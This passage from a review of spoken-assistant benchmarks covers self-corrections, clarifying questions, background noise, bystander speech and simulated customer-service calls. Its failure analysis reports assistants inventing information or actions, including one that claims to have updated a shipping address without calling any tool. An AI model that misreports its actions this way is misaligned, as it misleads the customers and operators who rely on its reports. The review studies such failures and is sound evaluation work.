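| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 10 of 17 | 10.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 6 of 17 | 16.9% | 19.2% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 8 of 17 | 17.9% | 14.1% |
| Cascade | 45% | 3 of 17 | not reported | 33.0% |
| Grok | 43% | 5 of 17 | 41.6% | 25.5% |
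| Ultravox | 41% | 6 of 17 | 23.2% | 47.9% |

Lin and colleagues say that 21 requests contain self-corrections, but all the published scores are multiples of 1/17, so they seem to have scored only 17. The gap between GPT-Realtime and the cascade is still unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few requests, the systems that scored between them could easily change order.

Lin and colleagues conclude that self-corrections are difficult for all systems, but the figures support this more strongly for some systems than for others. GPT-Realtime passed 59% of the requests with self-corrections and 60% of all requests, so these were about as hard for it as the rest of the test. The cascade passed 45% of all requests but 18% of those with self-corrections, and Gemini Live 3.1 passed 54% and 35%. Nobody recorded the same requests without the corrections, so some of these differences may be because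 the tasks themselves were harder.

In one request, the speaker changes the destination from Rome to Milan and the date from 1 June to 3 June. Gemini Live 3.1 searched for flights to Rome 2.27 seconds before the speaker had finished. The cascade called its first tool after the speaker had finished, but it also searched for Rome. According to Lin and colleagues, its recogniser had finalised the first part of the request before the correction arrived, and the language model never received the new destination. GPT-Realtime, Gemini Live 2.5 and Ultravox all sent the right values, but only GPT-Realtime also gave a satisfactory spoken reply. Ultravox interrupted the speaker to announce that it would update a passport number.

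Early tool calls differ in how much harm they can do. If a user says Rome and then corrects it to Milan, an early flight search for Rome changes nothing, and the assistant can search again. An early booking to Rome is much harder to undo. The pass rate counts both as failures, because any call beyond the expected ones fails the request. It therefore overstates the harm from systems that look things up early and then correct themselves. A developer could reduce the real risk by letting an assistant search early but making it wait before it books.

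*A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) describes a later system that tries to respond quickly while still waiting for the full request. Its front end fills a pause with a phrase such as "Okay, I am here" and keeps listening, so the tool call that follows usually includes the complete request. This also gives the system a high interruption rate on Full-Duplex-Bench-v3. A turn-based version of Ultravox did better on some measures because it never called a tool early.

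Models also struggle with corrections even when they have the complete recording. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) contains 452 unscripted conversations from 47 speakers, about 15 hours of audio with hesitations, restarts and background noise. Each model received the conversation so far, replied only to the last turn, and passed if its reply met every criterion that the contributors had written for that conversation. The "voice editing" conversations (117, according to Scale Labs' *AudioMultiChallenge* leaderboard) contain corrections within an utterance and changes to earlier requests, often followed by a request for a summary. On these, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest pass rate, 49.6%. GPT-Realtime passed 22.2% with text replies and 17.1% with spoken ones, and the average over all models was 18.0%.

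These pass rates are probably lower than what users would experience. Contributors deliberately tried to make GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro fail and ended each conversation when it did, so every conversation in the set had already caused one of these models to fail. The scores are useful for comparing models, with some bias against those two, but they don't measure how often ordinary corrections go wrong.

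The cascades in this test did much better than the cascade in Full-Duplex-Bench-v3. Whisper transcribed each complete turn, and a text model wrote the reply. On the 385 conversations that did not depend on background sounds or interruptions, a cascade with GPT-5 passed 51.2%. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received the audio directly, passed 55.6% and 47.5%. The comparison is indirect because the 385 conversations also test skills other than following corrections, but it suggests that a transcript of the whole turn contains most of what a model needs to follow a correction, and that the cascade in the live test did badly because it received the request in pieces.

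Overall scores on the benchmark have improved quickly. With spoken replies, the August 2025 version of GPT-Realtime scored 20.4% and version 1.5 scored 34.7%. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that GPT-Realtime-2 reached 48.5% at its highest reasoning setting. Separate results for corrections are not available for the newer versions.

### Noticing that something is missing

When part of a request is lost, a voice assistant should ask for it. *Pardon?* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven audio models do this. The researchers took 1,000 items from each of two collections of spoken questions and replaced the words that contained the answer with silence or noise, so that a human listener could no longer answer. A model got full credit if it identified what was missing and asked for it, half credit for a general refusal such as "I don't know", and none for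 a guess. They also measured accuracy on the original recordings and on copies with only an unimportant word masked.

| Model | Conversational questions: accuracy | Conversational questions: repair score | Longer, harder recordings: accuracy | Longer, harder recordings: repair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5% | 63.0 | 65.7% | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 25.4 | 43.8% | 36.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 82.2% | 6.2 | 40.6% | 11.4 |
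| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3% | 1.0 | 53.5% | 5.4 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 70.8% | 14.2 | 39.5% | 27.7 |
| Baichuan-Omni | 70.3% | 3.1 | 51.5% | 3.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 5.5% | 37.7 | 29.1% | 10.1 |

Accuracy on intact recordings is a poor guide to whether a model will ask for missing words. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 77.3% of the conversational questions correctly but almost never asked. Gemini 2.5 had by far the best repair score on those questions but one of the lower ones on the harder recordings. The half credit for refusals also inflates the scores. Gemini's 63.0 could mean that it asked for the missing words 63% of the time, or that it asked 26% of the time and refused the other 74%. The difference matters to a caller because a request for the street number keeps the call going, while "I don't know" may end it.

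Huang and colleagues tested a single reply, so they didn't measure whether asking for unclear details led to the right result. They also used general-purpose models, so a product that instructs its model to ask might do better.

Another approach is to detect the recogniser's errors before the language model acts on them. Recognisers often attach a confidence score to each word, but omitted words have no score. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by adding small detectors to an existing recogniser, Nvidia's Parakeet. One detects omitted words, and others detect words that the recogniser got wrong because the sound was bad or the word was unfamiliar. The language model then chooses a question to suit the problem, such as asking the caller to repeat a word or spell a name.

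The detector for omitted words found 92.42% of the omissions when the researchers replaced a stretch of the recording with complete silence, but only 56.36% on average across nine kinds of simulated distortion. It found 46.17% with background noise and 23.60% with reverberation, the echo of a room. These percentages are based on tokens, the word fragments that the recogniser produces. When omissions are counted in whole words, the detector found 63% for silenced stretches and 21% for reverberation.

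The low figure for reverberation may matter less than it seems, because the echo raised the recogniser's word error rate (WER) only from 13.61% to 13.77% and so probably caused few omissions. With background noise, the rate rose to 17.57% and the detector missed more than half of the omissions. The test also doesn't cover turns that the assistant ended too early, because the missing words then come after the end of the recording and leave no gap in it.

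The detector for misheard words also raises false alarms, flagging 9.64% of correctly recognised words on distorted speech. If these alarms were independent, a ten-word request with no errors would have a 64% chance of triggering at least one unnecessary question. On clean speech with various accents, the detector flagged only 1.13% of correct words, which lowers that chance to about 11%. An assistant that asks about every flagged word would tire callers on noisy lines, where clarifying questions are most needed.

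The complete system did reduce errors. After up to three rounds of clarifying questions, the word error rate (WER) on noisy financial calls fell from 17.57% to 12.12%. On two sets of 100 spoken instructions, distortion lowered a language model's ratings of the answers from 86.0 to 75.3 and from 83.9 to 69.1, and clarification raised them to 82.7 and 82.5. In all of these tests, a language model played the caller and a synthetic voice spoke its replies without any noise, whereas a real caller on a bad line would have to reply on the same line.

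### Human and synthetic speech

WildASR, Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 and Audio MultiChallenge use human recordings, and Peng and colleagues measured detection mostly on human recordings with simulated distortion. InteractionBench uses synthetic speech for every user turn. Synthetic speech can be much easier to transcribe than real speech. Tay and colleagues found that Whisper's word error rate (WER) was 21.7% on their English recordings of children, but 3.7% when a speech synthesiser read the transcripts of those recordings in a childlike voice. The synthetic voices had the right pitch but lacked the children's hesitations and unsteady pronunciation.

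The difference was much smaller in Audio MultiChallenge. Gosai and colleagues transcribed the human turns with Whisper and had a synthetic voice read them out. When models replied in text, the pass rate rose by 7.5% in relative terms, or one to three percentage points for most models and five for GPT-Realtime. When they replied in speech, it fell slightly. The synthetic speech included Whisper's transcription errors, which could have made some requests harder and hidden part of the advantage of cleaner speech.

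Synthetic replies can also make clarification look easier than it is. Peng and colleagues first had their simulated callers answer in the same clear voice for every original speaker. For speakers with Indian accents, three rounds of questions lowered the WER from 6.08% to 4.72%. When the replies imitated the original speaker's accent, the WER fell only to 5.15%, so the clear voice accounted for about a third of the improvement.

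The main limitation of synthetic speech in timing tests is that researchers choose the pauses. Every pause in InteractionBench's pause test lasts 1.5 seconds, and there is no background noise. The results show which systems tolerate a pause of that length, but not how many real callers a one-second threshold would cut off. Human recordings contain natural pauses, but a recorded speaker can't respond to an interruption by stopping, starting again or talking over the assistant. To choose a threshold, a developer would need to know how long callers pause in the service's own calls, including those in which the assistant spoke too soon.

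## Experiments that change only the audio or the transcript

Systems usually score worse on recordings from a noisy street than on recordings from an office, but the speakers and their requests differ too. To measure the effect of the noise alone, researchers run a matched test, in which they give a system the same task twice and change only one thing. Tay and colleagues did this by adding echo and bursts of noise to copies of their recordings. The same method can compare a typed request with its spoken version, or a correct transcript with one produced by a speech recogniser.

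### Subtracting one score from the other

Suppose a developer gives an assistant 200 recorded requests, then the same 200 with street noise mixed in.

| | Right with noise | Wrong with noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without noise | 134 | 26 | 160 |
| Wrong without noise | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. If b requests succeed only without noise and c succeed only with it, the loss is (b − c)/n, here (26 − 6)/200, or 10 points. Its standard error is

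√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

which comes to 2.7 points. If the developer had used different requests for the two conditions, the same scores would have had a standard error of 4.3 points, and it would have taken about 500 requests per condition to reach the same precision.

The six requests that succeeded only in the noisy run probably did so by chance. Language models usually generate their output partly at random, so the same input can lead to a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Some of the 26 failures may also be due to chance. Running the clean recordings twice would show how many results change by chance alone.

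Now suppose a second assistant gets 55% of the clean requests right and 53% of the noisy ones. It is less sensitive to noise, but the first assistant still handles more of the noisy requests. Ivry and colleagues point out that accuracy under noise and sensitivity to noise are different quantities. An assistant can have low sensitivity simply because it fails at most requests, even clear ones. A developer who wants an assistant for use on the street should compare 70% with 53%. A developer who is considering paying for noise suppression should look at the losses, because even perfect suppression would gain about 10 points for the first assistant and 2 for the second.

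Subtracting the scores also assumes that the right answer stays the same. If noise completely hides the "fifteen" in an address, the assistant should ask for the number. A test that still requires an immediate order would count that question as an error and a lucky guess as correct.

### Finding where the loss occurs

A developer can run a series of matched tests to find out which part of a system lowers performance the most. The numbers here are also invented, and each row differs from the one above in one way.

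| What the language model receives | Tasks completed | Loss from the row above | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed requests | 90% | | |
| Human transcripts of the same requests, spoken freely | 82% | 8 points | Wording |
| A recogniser's transcripts of those recordings | 76% | 6 points | Recognition errors |
| A recogniser's transcripts after adding noise | 68% | 8 points | Noise |

A perfect recogniser would recover at most 14 of the 22 points lost between the first and last rows. The other 8 come from the way people phrase spoken requests, and only changes to the language model or its instructions could recover them. A developer who has only the first and last rows can't separate these losses and may decide to buy a better recogniser. RVtech's *Audio2Tool Leaderboard* uses results like those in the second row as upper bounds, labelling entries that received correct transcripts "oracle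 ASR" and not counting them as audio models. An audio-native model might exceed such a bound by using information in the speaker's tone that no transcript contains.

The size of each loss can depend on the order of the steps. Tay and colleagues' bursts of noise hurt performance far more on conversation than on read speech, so a developer who added noise only to read sentences would conclude that noise hardly matters.

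### Trackers trained on typed conversations

*How Robust R U?* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2021) is an early study that found a much larger drop, but it changed several things at once. It tested a leading dialogue state tracker, a component many systems relied on before language models could call tools. These trackers turn a conversation into a record of what the user wants, such as a hotel at Fisherman's Wharf in the expensive price range. The tracker had learned from typed conversations about Cambridge in England, and the study tested it on recordings of 107 conversations in which one person helped another find hotels, restaurants and sights in San Francisco. The test became part of the tenth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC10).

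Every value in the tracker's record was right after 54.27% of the user's turns in typed conversations, but after only 0.43% in spoken ones, or about 4 turns out of 936. This measure is harsh because one wrong value makes the whole record count as wrong, and that value can stay there for the rest of the conversation. The researchers also calculated an F1 score for the individual values, which combines the share of recorded values that are right with the share of right values that the tracker recorded.

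| Test conversations | F1 score for values |
|---|---|
| Typed, about Cambridge | 90.80 |
| Spoken, about San Francisco, human transcripts | 48.61 |
| Spoken, about San Francisco, recogniser's transcripts of the user | 43.17 |

The recogniser had a word error rate of 24%, yet its errors account for only about 5 of the 48 points lost. The rest came from a step that changed both the city and the speaking style, so the study can't separate the effect of hesitant speech from that of unfamiliar hotel names. Recognition errors did more damage in a second task, in which a system had to notice when a question, such as one about the price of parking, could be answered only from a list of frequently asked questions. In one transcript, the recogniser turned "cost" into "coast".

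The next edition of the challenge separated these factors better. *Adapting Text-based Dialogue State Tracker for Spoken Dialogues* (Yoon, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the entries. The organisers provided three spoken versions of a large collection of typed conversations. A synthetic voice read the user's lines in the first, people read them in the second, and people put them into their own words in the third. All 11 systems did worse on human readings than on synthetic ones, and the share of turns with a fully correct record fell by 4.7 points on average. Rewording lowered it by less than one more point. This suggests that the new city caused much of the drop in 2021. But someone who rewords a script doesn't have to work out what to ask for, so the rewording was probably a milder test than real conversation.

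Yoon and colleagues adapted a text-based tracker to speech by adding components one at a time and testing on synthetic speech. Replacing misspelled names with the closest match in a list built from Wikipedia raised the share of fully correct records from 26.2% to 34.1%. A model that rewrote the recogniser's transcripts to look like the original text raised it only from 40.3% to 41.6%, but this gain probably understates the model's value. The researchers added it last, when the other components may already have been correcting many of the same errors, and on its own it had cut the share of wrong values from 31.7% to 25.9%.

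### The same request typed and spoken

Language models handle unfamiliar names and loose phrasing much better than those trackers, but giving them the same request as speech instead of text has lowered some models' scores far more than others'. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gave eight systems the same questions and instructions as text and as speech, most of it synthetic. Its overall score, out of 100, covers general knowledge, following instructions and refusing harmful requests.

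| System | Text | Speech | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o | 89.5 | 87.2 | 2.3 |
| Cascade of Whisper and a small Llama model | 81.4 | 79.1 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 64.6 | 55.4 | 9.2 |
| DiVA | 81.1 | 55.7 | 25.4 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 74.3 | 37.5 | 36.8 |
| VITA | 75.4 | 34.7 | 40.8 |

LLaMA-Omni is built on the same Llama model as the second cascade and takes in speech through part of Whisper, so neither component explains its loss, which probably comes from how its developers joined the two. LLaMA-Omni refused 98.5% of harmful requests in text but only 11.4% in speech, so a text-only safety test would have missed a serious problem. GPT-4o Audio, which accepted only speech, scored 86.4, almost as high as the cascade with GPT-4o.

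Chen and colleagues also rewrote questions to include typical speaking mistakes and had a synthetic voice read them. Mispronounced words lowered the average rating of the answers by 20%, self-corrections such as "the nocebo I mean, the placebo phenomenon" by 13%, and grammar mistakes by 3%. For the cascade with the small Llama model, ratings fell 14% with mispronounced words but less than 3% with self-corrections. This system received the whole question before answering, which may not happen in live use.

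These systems date from 2024. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on tool calls and found that their scores fell only a few points when requests were spoken instead of typed. The test used 313 conversations from Confetti, a text benchmark, each ending in a request that needs a tool. Synthetic voices read the requests aloud, and the study compared the models' scores on the typed request, the audio, and a transcript of the audio from OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe. The scores give partial credit for text values that come close to the right answer.

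| Model | Typed request | Audio | Recogniser's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

Using audio instead of a transcript changed scores by at most 1.5 points, where one point is about three requests. The losses are probably smaller than they would be in a real call, because only the last message was spoken and the model received everything before it as correct text. In a real call, earlier mishearings would still be in the conversation history.

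The small average drops also hide many changes in individual results. Laskar and colleagues tested each model on 1,878 pairs of typed and spoken requests, using six synthetic voices. Qwen3-Omni got the typed request exactly right and the spoken one wrong in 329 pairs (17.5%), although its average score fell by only 1.8 points. Either it did better on the spoken version of many other requests, or many of the failures still earned partial credit. The researchers also allowed some randomness in the output of models that support it, so without a second run on the typed requests, it is unclear how many of these failures the audio caused.

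The most common failure was a wrong value, such as a misheard name, at 57% for Gemini, 54% for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 40% for Qwen3-Omni. In a quarter to over a third of cases, the model made the wrong basic decision about using a tool. If the audio caused these errors, and not chance, better recognition of individual words might not fix them.

Vague wording lowered scores far more than speech did. Qwen3-Omni's score fell by 24.6 points when language models rewrote the typed requests to replace names and dates with phrases like "that day", even though the earlier conversation was meant to supply the missing details. People often refer back to things this way in conversation, so a benchmark made by reading well-specified written requests aloud leaves out much of the difficulty.

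In *Audio2Tool*, Pahwa, Beedu and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the details of a request. They generated about 30,000 commands for cars, homes and wearable devices and had cloned voices speak them over recordings of engine, road and room noise. They tested the same language models on both the correct text and Whisper's transcripts. The figures below are for Google's Gemma 12B.

| Kind of request | Right tool, correct text | Right tool, Whisper | Tool and all values right, correct text | Tool and all values right, Whisper |
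|---|---|---|---|---|
| One command with a value | 78.3% | 75.2% | 12.3% | 9.7% |
| Several commands at once | 59.2% | 50.4% | 37.6% | 30.8% |
| A command within long irrelevant speech | 80.8% | 69.1% | 45.0% | 35.9% |
| A command with a self-correction | 73.6% | 64.2% | 45.9% | 36.3% |
| A conversation of 4–8 turns | 55.7% | 44.9% | 29.9% | 21.6% |

Whisper's errors lowered scores by 3 to 12 points, but most failures to get every value right also occurred with the correct text. The smallest drop was on commands as simple as "Set the temperature to 72", where Gemma got everything right only 12.3% of the time. Gemma did much better on harder requests, so its low score may be due to the format of its answers or the strict matching rather than the difficulty of the commands. A better recogniser would raise the score on these commands by less than three points.

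### Adding noise

Laskar and colleagues mixed sounds from cars, traffic, cafés and kitchens into their requests at signal-to-noise ratios of 20, 15, 10 and 5 dB. They tested only Qwen3-Omni this way, and its accuracy fell modestly as the noise increased. But the noise may not have hidden many words. Whisper's WER on one set of synthetic voices was 4.9% without noise and about 8.2% at all four noise levels, although the noise had about thirty times as much power at 5 dB as at 20 dB. In a check of 300 clips, human listeners found that 94.3% of the noisy clips conveyed the content, compared with 97.7% of the clean ones. The result is good evidence that this model tolerates background noise that leaves the words audible, but little evidence of how it handles noise that covers them.

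Other tests found larger effects. *BFCL Audio* (2026), which has about 6,200 spoken tool-calling tasks with accents, stumbles and noise, reports that noise made every system noticeably worse and that even the best dropped by about 10%. Pahwa and colleagues tested babble, a mechanical hum and sudden sounds at 15, 5 and −5 dB and also reported a significant decline. At −5 dB, the noise has about three times the power of the speech, a much higher ratio than in Laskar and colleagues' loudest condition. The studies also differ in their models and tasks, so louder noise may not be the only reason their results differ.

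Recordings made in real surroundings are harder to match. In *WearVox*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded people loosely following scripts in offices, cars, parks and near building sites, using AI glasses worn by one of them. Accuracy was 3% to 15% lower outdoors for most systems. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, did as well in noisy outdoor recordings as in quiet indoor ones, and Kimi-Audio did much better outdoors. The researchers attribute this to Gemini's reasoning and Kimi-Audio's training on noisy speech.

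The mix of tasks could also explain these results, because the indoor and outdoor recordings contain different requests. The researchers suggest that they recorded the two question-answering tasks mainly in quiet indoor places. If so, a larger share of the outdoor recordings would be tool calls. Even if noise had no effect, Kimi-Audio's score would then rise outdoors, because it got 63% of tool calls right but at most 31.5% on either kind of question. GPT-4o Audio's score would fall, because it got more than half of the questions right but only 8.9% of tool calls, where it often ignored the instructions and simply replied. The 3–15% drops and the reasoning model's apparent immunity are therefore weak evidence of what noise does.

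### Other people's voices

Background noise can hide a user's words, and speech from bystanders can add words the user didn't say. *WearVox* tested whether assistants responded when the wearer addressed them and stayed silent when the wearer or someone nearby was talking to another person. Of the 1,082 recordings, 582 were side conversations, so a system that never responded would be right 54% of the time. GPT-4o Audio was right 66% of the time, a cascade of Whisper and GPT-5 74%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 88%. Reasoning raised Gemini's result to 91% but delayed its first output by almost a second.

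Lin and colleagues also ran a matched test on these recordings, using two versions of a speech model they trained on top of Llama 4. One received a single signal that combined the sound from the glasses' microphones. The other also received the sound from one microphone, and the two signals together carry information about where a voice is coming from. The extra signal raised accuracy on side conversations from 85.4% to 93.9% and on tool calls from 58.5% to 63.9%, but made almost no difference to answering questions. Phone calls usually carry only one channel, so an assistant on a phone line usually can't use this remedy.

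Pahwa and colleagues included recordings in which a second speaker gives a rival command, for example asking for a temperature of 72 while the main speaker asks for directions home. The best system, a cascade of Whisper and Gemma 27B, chose the right tool in 50.5% of these recordings and got everything right in 15.7%. On short direct commands, it was right 87.9% of the time. These recordings have no version without the second speaker, so it is unknown how much of the drop the rival voice caused.

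Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Still Between Us?*, isolated the effect of a second voice by keeping the words the same. For example, a user asks, "Should we order the new pasta?" and someone else interjects, "No, let's just get the usual." An assistant that doesn't notice the change of speaker will treat the interjection as the user's own correction. They synthesised such exchanges in two voices, and also in a single voice when one person could plausibly have said everything. They kept only recordings that Whisper transcribed without error, so recognition errors are unlikely to explain the failures.

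The study's rule was that an assistant should use an interjection that helps with the user's request, such as a correction or a suggestion, and ignore the rest. Five existing models followed this rule in only 19–24% of the two-voice recordings, which may understate their ability, since nobody had told them the rule. ChatGPT-4o-audio followed it in 21% of cases, but another language model rated its replies 4.06 out of 5 for helpfulness. Instructions about the second speaker raised Qwen2.5-Omni's rate from 24% to 37%, mostly because it then tended to ignore every interjection, including useful ones.

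The comparison between one voice and two is stronger evidence. Lee and colleagues scored the overlap between a model's replies to the two versions from 0 to 1. ChatGPT-4o-audio scored 0.93 and Kimi-Audio 0.99, so the change of voice had almost no effect on their replies. Other models scored lower, such as Qwen3-Omni at 0.39, but this doesn't prove that they noticed the second speaker, since a model can word the same answer differently each time.

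After training on interruptions, Qwen2.5-Omni followed the rule in 82% of the two-voice recordings, up from 24%, but it had largely learned to recognise the wording of an interruption. It responded to 67% of the single-voice recordings as if someone had interrupted. Adding single-voice copies of the same sentences to the training data reduced these false responses to 16%, and the model still followed the rule in 83% of the two-voice recordings. A test with only two-voice recordings would have made both trained versions look equally good.

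### Mixed-in noise and real rooms

Like Tay and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that synthetic speech was easier for systems than human speech. All six systems they compared got better ratings on synthetic versions of 200 questions than on recordings of the same questions that people had made on their own devices. The difference was small for the Llama cascade (4.22 against 4.04 out of 5) and large for VITA (3.21 against 2.15). The systems' ratings also fell more with real regional accents than with synthetic ones. Lee and colleagues' trained model followed the rule 60% of the time on 100 recordings of real interruptions, taken from meetings, a television sitcom and the researchers' own sessions, compared with 83% on synthetic speech. The real recordings contain different exchanges, so only part of that gap may be due to the voices.

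For these reasons, Laskar and colleagues call synthetic audio an "optimistic deployment proxy" and argue that real speech is likely to be harder still. That is a good argument that accuracy would be lower on real speech, but it doesn't show whether adding noise to synthetic speech understates how much noise reduces accuracy. Tay and colleagues' results suggest that it does, because noise did more harm in conversation than in read speech, and a synthetic voice reading a request is closer to read speech. A real room also adds echo, distance from the microphone and people talking nearby, which a simple mix of voice and traffic leaves out.

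But mixing can also exaggerate the effect. People speak louder when they can hear the noise, many phones filter out background sound before sending the audio, and a caller can step indoors or repeat a word. A direct test would be to record the same people making the same requests in a quiet room and on a street, then compare the loss in performance on the street with the loss from mixing street noise into the quiet recordings. None of these studies made that comparison.

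## Whole tasks with simulated callers

The matched tests score one reply or one tool call. In a whole phone call, a misheard name early on can block every later step, but the caller can also object or spell the name, which gives the assistant a chance to recover. Having people repeat thousands of calls under controlled conditions would be slow and expensive, so several groups use a simulated caller, a program that plays the customer, and check afterwards whether the assistant changed the company's records correctly.

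### How a simulated call works

Researchers at Princeton and at Sierra, which sells customer-service assistants, published *τ-Voice* in March 2026. Its 278 tasks cover a shop (114), a telecom company (114) and an airline (50). The tasks come from an older benchmark of typed conversations, so the researchers could compare speech with text on the same problems. Each task includes a goal for the customer, the company's policy, the tools the assistant may use and a database of orders or accounts. In one task, a customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address.

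The program produces the caller's side of the conversation. GPT-4.1 writes what the caller says next, with fillers such as "um" and with "at" in place of "@". A speech synthesiser reads this in one of seven voices with different accents. The program mixes in traffic or chatter and adds a sudden sound, such as a barking dog, about once a minute. It sometimes makes the caller cough or say "hold on" to someone else. It then compresses the audio to telephone quality, muffles parts of it as if the caller had moved away from the microphone, and drops about 2% of the audio frames, as a poor connection would.

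The call advances in steps. In each step the assistant receives 200 milliseconds of the caller's audio and returns 200 milliseconds of its own, so both can talk at the same time. The commercial voice services in the test measure time by the audio they have received, not by the clock, so the simulation can pause between steps while GPT-4.1 works out the caller's next reply, without adding silence to the audio the assistant receives.

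Fixed rules and language models determine when the simulated caller speaks. The caller waits for one second of silence before answering. While the assistant is talking, one language model decides every two seconds whether the caller should interrupt, and another decides whether the caller should say "mm-hmm". If the assistant talks over the caller, the caller stops speaking after one second.

When the call ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in after correct handling. A language model also checks whether the assistant told the customer everything it had to. The score is the share of tasks that the assistant completes in a single attempt.

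The jigsaw call with Google's Gemini Live had street noise in the background and lasted about three minutes. The caller interrupted eight times, the line dropped frames 12 times, and the assistant talked over the caller five times. When the assistant asked which problem to handle first, the caller cut in with "Jigsaw first." The assistant stopped talking, then stayed silent for five seconds until the caller spoke again. Later the caller said "Give me a moment" to someone else, and the assistant replied, "Sure, take your time."

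### Typed and spoken versions of the same tasks

The researchers tested one voice system each from OpenAI, Google and xAI under two conditions. In the clean condition, the caller has an American accent and never interrupts, and there is no background noise, but the audio is still telephone quality. The realistic condition adds all the accents, noises and interruptions. The averages give the three companies' tasks equal weight.

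| Tasks | GPT-5, typed | GPT-4.1, typed | xAI, clean / realistic | OpenAI, clean / realistic | Google, clean / realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 81% | 76% | 48% / 39% | 71% / 45% | 45% / 30% |
| Airline | 83% | 53% | 46% / 36% | 48% / 40% | 28% / 30% |
| Telecom | 90% | 34% | 58% / 40% | 28% / 21% | 20% / 18% |
| Average | 85% | 54% | 51% / 38% | 49% / 35% | 31% / 26% |

The voice systems scored 34 to 54 points below GPT-5 before the researchers added any noise, and lost another 5 to 14 points afterwards. Poor line conditions therefore explain the smaller part of the gap.

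GPT-5 is a demanding baseline, however, because it can reason at length before answering, while a voice system has to reply within about a second. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length first, completed only 54% of the typed tasks, three points more than xAI's system did on clean audio. Measured against GPT-4.1, xAI's system lost four times as many points to realistic conditions as to speech. Neither comparison is a matched test, because the text models and the voice systems are different models.

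The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On the telecom tasks, xAI's voice system beat GPT-4.1 by 24 points. The shop tasks allow the fairest comparison, because GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 scored similarly there, so the choice of baseline matters little. On these tasks, the three voice systems averaged 55% on clean audio, 21 to 26 points below the two baselines, and lost another 17 points under realistic conditions. OpenAI's system, the best of the three, lost most of its points under realistic conditions, dropping only 5 to 10 points on clean audio and then another 26.

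Later scores suggest that weaker reasoning caused much of the original gap. By Sierra's own account, the best result on *τ-Voice* rose from 30% for an OpenAI model from August 2025 to 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast in April 2026. The April score was 29 points above the best system in the March paper, and Sierra credits most of the jump to the model's ability to reason before it speaks. The best typed score was still about 85%.

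Riley (2026) reports for the technology news site SiliconANGLE that by October, OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 had reached 74.5% and Grok Voice 3.0, made by SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), 71.6%. With 278 tasks, a three-point difference between two systems could easily be chance. In this test, GPT-Live-1 passed its reasoning to a text model, GPT-6 Astra. The caller's audio was no easier than before, so the March figures are a poor guide to how well current systems can handle it.

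### Accents, interruptions and noise

*τ-Voice* added the parts of the realistic condition to the shop tasks one at a time to find out which part lowered scores.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| With accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| With interruptions and other turn-taking | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
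| All together | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

On average, accents lowered scores by 10 points, turn-taking by 7 and noise by 4, but the effects differed sharply between companies. Accents lowered the score of xAI's system by 18 points and Google's by one. Interruptions lowered Google's score by 11 points, while xAI's rose by four.

Several of these differences are too small to interpret. With 114 tasks per condition, a difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of up to 6.6 points, or somewhat less if the same tasks tend to fail in both conditions. The standard error is about 3.8 points for averages over three systems. The effect of accents is therefore fairly certain, the effect of turn-taking is likely, and the effect of noise could be zero. The researchers ran the main conditions on the shop tasks twice. Pooling the two runs lowered OpenAI's clean score from 71% to 68%, so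 the second run alone probably scored about 65%, a change larger than the measured effect of noise.

The systems also behaved very differently in conversation. Under realistic conditions, OpenAI's system spoke before the caller had finished in 14% of turns, Google's in 21% and xAI's in 84%. But OpenAI's system correctly ignored only 6% of backchannels, coughs and remarks to other people, so it stopped or responded at almost any sound from the caller. The other two ignored just over half. This may be why interruptions and backchannels lowered the score of OpenAI's system by 14 points.

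### What went wrong in failed calls

Two people listened to 91 failed calls to find the first serious mistake in each. Some of the calls came from tasks where text models succeeded but most voice systems failed even on clean audio. The rest came from tasks where most voice systems succeeded on clean audio but failed under realistic conditions.

| First serious mistake | Failed on clean audio | Failed only under realistic conditions |
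|---|---|---|
| Assistant reasoned wrongly | 13 | 16 |
| Assistant misheard | 10 | 16 |
| Assistant invented information or actions | 6 | 6 |
| Assistant didn't respond, or misjudged when the caller was speaking | 1 | 4 |
| Call ran out of time | 4 | 1 |
| Simulated caller made a mistake | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 43 | 48 |

Reasoning errors were at least as common as mishearing in both groups. One assistant told the customer "I've updated your shipping address" without having called any tool. Others did the first part of a request and forgot the rest. Better speech recognition would not have prevented these errors. But the most frequent obstacle was authentication. Assistants failed to record names and email addresses correctly even when the caller spelled them letter by letter, and they could do nothing else without the right account.

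### Collecting one exact value

Ray and Barres built τ-Elicitation to isolate this obstacle. In each of its 200 core tasks, the assistant calls a customer to fill in a missing database field, such as a name, an email address or the name of a medicine, and must record the value exactly. Half of the values are deliberately hard. Each system ran every task three times: once on an ordinary line, once with heavy noise and once with a customer who interrupts and restarts.

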